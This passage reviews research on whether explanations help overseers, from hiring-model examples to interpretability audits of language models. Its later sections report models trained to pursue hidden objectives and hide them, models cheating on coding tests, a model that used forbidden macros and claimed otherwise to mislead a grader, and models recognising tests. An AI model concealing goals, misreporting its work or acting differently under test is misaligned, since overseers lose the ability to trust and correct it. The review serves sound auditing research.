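True but irrelevant information can also make people worse judges of a model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7 percent of the time, slightly less often than a rule that predicts everyone will pass. They showed 83 people the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little else beyond the candidates' profiles. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics, charts of each candidate's grades and the real results of similar candidates.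 All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

The people who saw everything agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the others. They also trusted it more than the people who saw least, and they were the most satisfied with the explanation. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the full rule. The groups were small, and of four questions about fairness and ethics, only the one about race showed a significant difference. Still, someone who chose a version based on surveys of trust or satisfaction would have chosen the most misleading one.

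### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They describe the decision by a state $s$, which is the fact the decision-maker doesn't know, an action $a$, and a payoff $u(a,s)$. An ideal decision-maker sees some information $V$, knows how often each state goes with it, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. On average she gets

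$$R_V=E_V\Big[\max_a E\big[u(a,s)\,\big|\,V\big]\Big].$$

With no information about the case, she gets $R_\varnothing=\max_a E[u(a,s)]$. Let $X$ be everything known about the case, $Z$ the explanation, and $A^H$ the decisions people make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues define three values.

| Value | Most that anyone could gain | Part that the explanation conveys by itself |
|---|---|---|
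| Theoretical | $R_X-R_\varnothing$ | $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ |
| Human-complementary | $R_X-R_{A^H}$ | $R_{A^H\cup Z}-R_{A^H}$ |
| Behavioural | Average payoff of real people with the explanation, minus their average without it | |

The human-complementary value leaves out whatever people's own decisions already reflect. The behavioural value, which can be negative, comes from an experiment that gives the explanation to some people at random.

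For an overseer, the state can be "this model departs from my interests". Suppose the employer reviews many managers' models. She believes 30 percent of the models put a weight of −0.2 on gaps and the rest use the −0.05 she wants. She can approve a model or investigate it. An investigation costs 2 (in thousands of dollars) and corrects any fault it finds. Approving a model that departs from her interests costs 10. Without further information, approving everything would cost her an average of 3 per model, so she investigates everything, at a cost of 2 per model.

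If the overseer knew each model's weight on gaps, she would investigate only the 30 percent that depart from her interests, at an average cost of 0.6, so no summary can save her more than 1.4. A projection onto gaps saves the full 1.4, a projection onto degrees saves nothing, and a ranking of variables by importance falls in between. Suppose gaps rank first for 80 percent of the models that depart from her interests and 30 percent of the others. She would then investigate the 45 percent of models where gaps rank first and miss 6 percent of all models, at a cost of 0.45 × 2 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.5.

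The employer may already have some evidence from applicants' complaints. Suppose these complaints lead her to investigate 60 percent of the models that depart from her interests and 20 percent of the others, which costs her 1.84 per model. The last column of the table shows what each summary could add to the evidence from complaints, assuming that errors in the ranking are unrelated to who complains.

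| Summary | Saving by itself | Saving beyond her own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the degree | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking by importance | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Projection onto gaps | 1.40 | 1.24 |

These figures assume that she uses the summary perfectly. If she investigates a share $d$ of the departing models and a share $f$ of the others, her actual cost per model is $3-2.4d+1.4f$. Suppose that in an experiment, employers who see the projection onto gaps investigate 90 percent of the departing models and 10 percent of the rest. Their cost per model is 0.98, so the behavioural value is 1.84 − 0.98 = 0.86. They lose the other 0.38 because they misread or ignore a summary that contains all they need. Training might recover some of that loss, but it would not make the degree projection useful.

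With the figures above, the employer should investigate whenever the chance of a departure exceeds 2/10, or 20 percent. If she can't say how harmful her mistakes would be, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every such threshold. If one summary does at least as well as another at all of them, it is at least as good however harmful the mistakes are.

Some researchers have started designing explanations around these values. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, a variant of SHAP that measures the value of information by what it reveals about the state, not just about the prediction. In the paper's experiment, people made better decisions with ILIV-SHAP than with an existing method. Like the targeted explainer, it starts from what the reader needs to find out.

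### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has the inputs and the prediction:

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction. They treat the explanation as a calculation from the inputs and the prediction. An ideal doctor who has the patient's X-ray and the model's risk score could therefore do that calculation herself, and any decision she would make after reading the explanation is one she could have made before. She can also ignore the explanation, so it can't hurt her. If she has all the model's inputs, the prediction is worth nothing to her either, for the same reason.

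Real doctors don't use information perfectly, so an explanation might help one of them notice a shadow she had overlooked or judge whether the model's prediction is right in this case. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects an explanation to help is assuming that people use the available information imperfectly. The reader also needs some knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know how X-rays relate to disease can't tell a sensible attribution from a silly one, and an employer who doesn't know how much weight she wants on employment gaps can't do much with the weight the model gives them.

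The overseer's position differs because she doesn't have the function. Models C and D, the two invented income models, both give an applicant who earns $50,000 a score of 0.60, so even an ideal reasoner couldn't tell from that input and prediction which model the lender uses. A summary that reports the score at $55,000 would settle the question, and the overseer couldn't have calculated that score without the function. The summary helps her because the function is secret or complex. If she had a copy of it and unlimited time, the summary would again be no use to her.

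### What happened in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two published experiments in which an AI system helped people classify texts. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw a heatmap highlighting the words that influenced the model, some saw two similar reviews, and some saw a heatmap with randomly chosen words. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive, with several kinds of highlighting.

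| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | |
| Sentiment, beer | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | |

The random heatmap contains no information about how the model works, yet it produced about two thirds of the gain from the real heatmap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. In a study that compared the real heatmap only with no heatmap, the whole 0.10 gain would have appeared to come from the explanation. The intervals for the two heatmaps overlap, so the real one may have added nothing beyond the random one.

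The difference between the two tasks fits the human-complementary value. Without help, people were poor at spotting fake reviews, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reader could have gained. They could already tell whether a review was positive, and nearly all the explanations for that task added almost nothing to what their own decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the weak result before the experiment, but they made the calculation afterwards, so it doesn't yet test the method's predictions.

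The ideal reader's performance must also be estimated carefully, because every review is a different text and a naive calculation would match each one to its label, making the ideal reader look perfect. Guo and colleagues group similar texts and keep only groupings that perform about as well on new data as on the data used to form them. The estimated ceiling therefore depends on the grouping, and people who see the full text could in principle exceed it.

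### Reviews of many experiments

Guo and colleagues cite a review as evidence that explanations don't significantly improve decisions. The review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 370 measured effects, which Guo and colleagues call studies, from 106 experiments in 74 papers. It compares people working with an AI system to people alone and to the system alone, using Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference in performance divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than either people or the system alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$). Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

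People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people classified photographs of birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the system.

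Two later analyses are more favorable to explanations. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Most weren't. When people had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g=-0.31$). The estimate was positive when they had both ($g=0.30$), but it rests on only 24 effects and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set varied feedback at random, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. Still, it is plausible that people have to see an explanation succeed and fail before they can use it.

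*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. In these studies, people gained more from using the system, compared with working alone, when it gave an explanation ($p=0.002$). The finding is exploratory. The paper doesn't correct for the number of comparisons it makes, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in several other ways. Its human checks of the agents' work were also small.

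All of this evidence is indirect for an overseer, because the participants used a model's help to decide about individual reviews, pictures or patients, whereas an overseer decides whether to accept the model itself. She also can't compare herself with "the AI alone", since a model whose interests are in question can't be left to approve itself.

### An audit for toxic training data

One experiment by Guo and colleagues does concern a decision about a model. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. The judge saw a text and one model's continuation of it, and had to say which kind of model had written the continuation. The explanation listed the one to five internal features most active on the text, each with a short description. The judge was another language model, Qwen3-14B, which stood in for human auditors.

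| Features shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An ideal judge would have gained almost nothing from the fourth and fifth features, because the first three already contained nearly all the useful information. Qwen's accuracy kept rising as they were added, so it evidently hadn't used all the information in the first three. Even with all five, its accuracy was well below what was possible.

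The instructions also differed between the two conditions, since Qwen was told to act as a security analyst examining a language model only in the condition with features. That could have changed its answers, although it can't explain the rise from one feature to five, where the instructions stayed the same. A more basic limit is that the judge had to decide from a single text. A real auditor has one model and can collect thousands of texts from it, so a clue that raises accuracy by 0.04 on each could help far more across all of them. The judge was also a language model, so its use of the features doesn't show how people would use them.

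The result that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner also may not apply here, because two models can produce the same continuation with different internal activity. When that happens, the text and its continuation don't determine the explanation, so an ideal judge could learn something from it. The ceiling that Guo and colleagues calculate from the texts may then be too low.

### Planted flaws that nobody mentions

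The toxic comments are an example of a planted divergence, a known flaw that researchers put into a model to check whether a summary reveals it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to study flaws that the user doesn't suspect. An overseer who can't say where interests diverge is in the same position. In one task, a network estimates a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, and the network learned to use the tag, which has nothing to do with age. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

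They then checked that the network had actually learned the flaw. They took images that the network had placed in another age group, added the tag, and counted how many it now placed in the pre-puberty group. They classed a network as flawed if more than 85 percent moved, and as clean if fewer than 10 percent did for every signal they tested. An overseer should copy this step, because leaving out a flaw is a failure of the summary only if the model has that flaw.

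Their results for feature attributions depend on what the user knows. On tagged X-rays, the flawed network's attribution maps highlighted the tag. They scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that marks only the tag, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means identical images. But the maps of clean networks also highlighted the area around the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily conclude that a network relies on the tag when it actually ignores it. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the user knew about the blur.

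Without a tagged image, the user has to notice something odd in the maps for ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and clean networks on such images and concluded that the maps give no clear warning. For three of the four methods, however, the two sets of maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper calls weak. But a user has only one network and doesn't know what its maps would look like if it were clean. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from flawed and clean models, and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown flaws after all.

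Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. They warned only one of two groups about possible flaws. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Clean, warning | Flawed, warning |
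|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (attribution map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (reliance on named concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed network. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names, such as stripes, so the user has to think of the right concept. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. The results in the table are slightly more favourable, since SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the median rating for the flawed network from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a less enthusiastic overseer may still approve the model.

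Planted flaws can also show whether an elaborate audit does better than a simple one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes. It could only submit cases and read the predictions. Eight of the planted flaws reversed the effect of one variable, such as age. The language model found seven of them in all three of its attempts. It missed the eighth every time. That reversal changed the predictions for 18 percent of patients by a fairly small amount. A fixed script of standard queries found all eight.

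### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

A flaw that affects some groups more than others is closer to the employer's problem. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers. Some styles were better for exposing unfairness in the model as a whole, and others for exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. Some also raised people's confidence that the model was fair.

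In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) planted a bias against women in a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay on time. In one version, the model used the borrower's gender. In the other, it used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Participants judged ten applicants with the model's predictions, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed.

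The charts helped people notice the bias when gender was one of the features, but not when the model used the university instead. A bar next to a college's name may be accurate, but readers still have to work out whom the college admits. In both versions, the charts made people agree more with the biased predictions, so some people saw that the model was unfair and followed it anyway. A test has to record what participants do, because only asking them whether the model is fair would have missed this.

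Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model favoured one gender, and told some of them how strongly each university was linked to gender. After that, people who had seen the university version recognised the unfairness more often and predicted on-time repayment for more women. Telling people the size of a group difference amounts to a targeted summary. The charts resemble an agnostic one, since they describe everything the model uses and leave the reader to find the part that matters. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) similarly reports fairer parole decisions with a visual explanation designed to show the model's ethnic bias directly.

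### A test the overseer could run

The employer can combine these designs to test a summary before she relies on it.

1. She writes down which departures would make her refuse a model, what she can do about them, and roughly what a missed departure and a needless investigation cost.
2. A separate team trains models in pairs, one clean and one with a planted departure. Some of the plants should penalise gaps openly, some should work through a related variable such as age at graduation, and some should affect only graduates. The team confirms each plant by changing the relevant entries and watching the scores. It also keeps the accuracy of each pair similar, so that accuracy doesn't give the flawed model away.
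3. Before recruiting anyone, the team checks whether a simple statistical rule can pick out the flawed models from their summaries alone. It fits the rule on half of the pairs and tries it on the rest. The projection onto degrees would fail here, and the employer could drop it without paying for an experiment.
4. She recruits people who do this kind of review for a living and assigns them at random to the four groups in the table below. A language model can help with a rehearsal, but it can't replace them.
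5. She tells half of each group what sort of departure to look for and leaves the others to find it.
6. Everyone practises on a few models and learns the right answers. The models that count come afterwards and are new to them.
7. She records who approved and who investigated, then calculates the cost from the shares of flawed and clean models they investigated. Half of the test models are flawed, so she has to weight the results to match the 30 percent she expects in practice.

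| Group | What its members receive | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | Accuracy and some scored applicants | Shows what reviewers already manage |
| Irrelevant summary | The same, plus true facts in the same layout about variables that don't matter to her | Catches gains that come from extra attention, and false reassurance |
| Summary under test | The same, plus the summary | |
| Direct testing | The same, plus the results of a standard set of queries | Shows whether something simpler works as well |

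The number of reviewers she needs depends on the size of the effect. If 60 percent of people catch a flawed model without the summary and 80 percent with it, she needs about 80 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person judges one flawed model. To detect a difference of 0.03, like the one between the real and random heatmaps, she would need about 4,000 judgements in each group. A summary with such a small advantage over an irrelevant one is probably not worth the trouble.

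This experiment measures whether people can detect a departure in a fixed model. But in the delegation game, the developer knows which summary the overseer will demand and adapts his model to it. The employer should therefore add a round in which another team earns a bonus for each model that passes her summary but still rejects most applicants with gaps. If the team can do this easily, as the manager could when he cared only about invitations, she needs a different summary, even if her reviewers read the current one well.

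Planted departures may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures interpretability tools by how much they improve predictions of a language model's behaviour. It warns that gains on behaviours implanted by narrow training may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The same could be true of hiring models, since a planted penalty may be more clear-cut than a preference that developed over years of a manager's choices. The employer could include some retired models whose faults were discovered in use, and give them only to reviewers who don't know their history.

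## Summaries of language models

A hiring model takes a fixed set of entries and returns a score, so the employer can list the variables that a summary might cover. Because a language model takes any text and returns more text, it has no short list of input variables for a regression. The employer also can't set a limit on a paragraph as she can on a coefficient.

The divergence may also have a different source. The hiring manager's scores penalise résumé gaps because he wants them to. A language model might similarly flatter its users because flattery keeps them subscribed. But it might also flatter them because the people who rated its answers during training liked flattery, in which case the developer may be as unhappy about it as the overseer. Developers therefore audit their own models, often with the tools that an outside overseer would want.

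### What carries over from the formal results

The overseer can apply part of the theory to a language model by choosing something to measure. Suppose she records how often the model's feedback contains only praise across a large sample of prompts. In half of the prompts, users ask about their own work, which raises the rate by 0.2. In one prompt out of a hundred, the user claims to work for the model's developer, which raises it by 0.7. If the two are independent, the first accounts for 0.2² × 0.25 = 0.0100 of the variance in the rate and the second for 0.7² × 0.0099 = 0.0049. An agnostic explainer limited to one variable would pick the first, even if the overseer objects only to the second. The algebra of projections and the case for targeting the divergence are the same as for credit scores.

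Proposition 1 is harder to apply to language models, because a linear correction can't be added to a paragraph. To comply with a rule, the developer would have to train the model further, which could change behaviour that the overseer never measured. Theorem 2 requires the overseer to have some idea of where the disagreement lies, but with text there are too many possibilities to list. She will therefore often be searching for a disagreement instead of setting a rule about a known one.

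### Features, descriptions and comparisons

To search inside a model, researchers start with its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each word or piece of a word. A sparse autoencoder approximates each list of activations $h$ by a sum of a few standard parts:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j a_j(h)\,d_j.$$

The directions $d_j$, called features, are the same for every text. They are trained to reproduce the activations with a small squared error while nearly all the strengths $a_j$ are zero at any one word. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "criticism of regulation".

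Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary prose. One copy of the language model turns the activations into a description $z$, and a second copy turns the description back into activations $R(z)$. Training both copies reduces

$$E\big[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\big].$$

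The descriptions preserve 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. The objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. To test whether the two copies were using a private code, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

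Features and descriptions both summarise a model's activity in general, as an agnostic explainer does. A rare behaviour adds little to the average error, so either method may leave it out. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, lets the overseer ask about a particular concern, but her question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question changed their oracles' scores by about 10 percent. When they asked an oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

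Some summaries describe how a model changed during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data. Researchers can run the model from before and after fine-tuning on the same text and subtract one version's activations from the other's. The logit lens then shows which words the difference makes more likely. Researchers can also amplify the difference inside the model and read the exaggerated answers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two more methods. One keeps only the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights. The other exaggerates the differences between the two versions' word probabilities, which reveals words too unlikely to appear in normal answers.

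Comparing a model with an earlier version shows the overseer where she would disagree with the model only if the earlier version behaved as she wanted, because a flaw in both versions doesn't show up as a difference. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) add in *The Model Organism Lottery* that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference version to compare against.

The method in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) is closer to a targeted explainer, because it fits new features to the activity that a panel of reference models leaves unexplained. The paper tests it on two models with three planted objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the new features eliminated the planted behaviour, which had appeared in every answer. But the features came from conversations in which the objective was evident,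 so the test doesn't show that an auditor could have found the objective without knowing where to look.

### An audit with a known answer

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of a language model with a planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its designers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, some harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, and others harmful, such as not telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

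*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Szablewski and colleagues attribute the teams' success to inspecting sparse autoencoder features, one of several techniques used in the exercise. Two other techniques don't require access to the model's activations. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other makes it continue text outside any conversation. Both may reveal things the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

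Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on its training data. They cite a later experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which automated auditors succeeded with features fitted to the model's training data but failed when the features were fitted without the invented documents. The features may therefore have helped mainly by letting auditors search for those incriminating documents.

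To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fitted both features and descriptions to generic text and repeated the audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. An audit succeeded if the auditor's report showed that the model had learned of its habits as documented biases of reward models. The auditor could do this with descriptions, without access to the training data. Features didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not their common cause.

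The descriptions had an advantage because the model that wrote them started as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned from the invented documents. They mentioned reward models only when the researchers read activations from near the middle of the network. They helped the auditor explain the habits it noticed but did not significantly increase the number it found.

Auditors who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they concentrated on data from later stages.

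### AuditBench

To compare tools on more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours each, including flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 in total. Each version learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then went through one of two kinds of training not to confess it.

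After this training, the models rarely admitted to their behaviour but still showed it. The designers kept the behaviour on purpose, but a developer who trained a model only to give reassuring answers about itself could produce the same result by accident. The model's answers would pass the check, while the rest of its behaviour would stay the same.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model. The table shows how often it identified the behaviour with some of the tools.

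| Tools in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a text, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given start to the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
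| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auditor ended each attempt with ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none. An overseer deciding whether to reject a model also needs to know that false positive rate.

Tools that use activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. For the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

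Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can expose good evidence without helping the auditor. In two thirds of the attempts where the auditor could make the model continue a text, the auditor never did so. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, which led the auditor to follow false leads.

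The evidence did help in other cases. One model argued against AI regulation when asked about specific laws, and the auditor found this in only one of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in eight attempts with features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two text-based tools. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, so a stronger one might get more out of every tool.

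### Planted and natural behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection that planted behaviour is easier to find than natural behaviour. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under each method, but the tools' success still varied widely between methods, and the ranking of methods changed from one quirk to another. Mixing in unrelated training data made some quirks easier to find, although it might be expected to hide them.

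They then trained other models to imitate the first models' answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models but only 16.3 percent in the imitators. Building the quirk into a model's regular training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might develop, also usually made it harder to find. These results support the objection, although the models were far smaller than those most people use.

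The bias can also run the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. Across 19 models with the quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore fail on a planted behaviour partly because the planting harmed the model. The models also differed in their quirks and training methods, so damage may not fully explain the correlation.

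Training may not instil some behaviours at all. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with an unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unaltered model. The success rates in the table come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

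*Would this change your answer?* starts with odd answers that were not planted, mostly to prompts from real users. An investigating model edits the prompt, collects new answers and checks whether the oddity persists. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

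Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour, given either the conversation alone or the conversation and a tool's output. Features, descriptions and activation oracles did not improve its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when other models made the predictions.

A planted quirk often leaves something unrelated to the prompt in the activations, such as a secret word, which the auditor can look for. A natural behaviour usually depends on part of the prompt. The tools' descriptions tended to include both that part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. They explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed a behaviour.

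One reply is that an auditor with access to the model can try an edit instead of predicting its effect, and a complete investigation costs only one or two dollars. The paper accepts this but treats the failure to predict as a bad sign for questions that no edit can settle. Another reply is that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which the auditor then checks by other means. The paper responds with four published examples of explanations found with the help of descriptions. In each, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from an account of the behaviour alone.

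### Whether asking the model is enough

The best tools in AuditBench used only text, so an overseer may wonder whether she needs to look inside the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted decision rules in 720 copies of a small language model. Each copy makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts, but its rule uses only one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. An auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

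When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Features and the logit lens did not reliably help. Gradients seemed to track the facts that determined the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts and values appeared in the prompt.

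Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output provides about the decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If a truthful explanation already settles the rule, $I$ is zero. As in Guo and colleagues' framework, the value of a tool depends on what its user already knows.

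The experiment may underestimate how much an overseer can learn by asking a model about its decisions. Wang and colleagues found that one of the released models, trained to answer only yes or no, gave no reason when asked for one. A version retrained with the same rule did give reasons and was easier to audit. But an overseer would still have to check any explanation against the model's decisions.

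### Use before release

Anthropic used descriptions of activations in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one case reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an early version of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers later found independent evidence in the training data, which included examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

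The case from Mythos Preview is harder to confirm. The model had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, it was trying to mislead whoever graded the work, though its written output never mentioned a grader.

The researchers also used descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test, since a model may behave differently when it isn't being tested. They found such signs in more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its answers. They also found the signs in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally reduced the signs, as one would expect if they were genuine. But on a test of whether the model would use blackmail,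 there were fewer signs in the descriptions than in the model's own words, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long answer.

Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring words. They could test this only for claims about the text. It is uncertain whether the same patterns hold for claims about a grader or a test, which are the claims an overseer most needs to trust.

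Readers can compare the published excerpts with the conclusions drawn from them, and they can try the method themselves because the researchers released their code and trained versions for several open models. To repeat the Claude cases, they would need Claude's activations and, for the language problem, its training data. *Would this change your answer?* notes that Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 also use internal tools on questions with no known answer, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results.

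An outside overseer who relies on such reports is again accepting a summary from the developer. The developer chose the tool, the conversations and the layer of the network, so the overseer has the same reason as the employer to supply the test cases herself.
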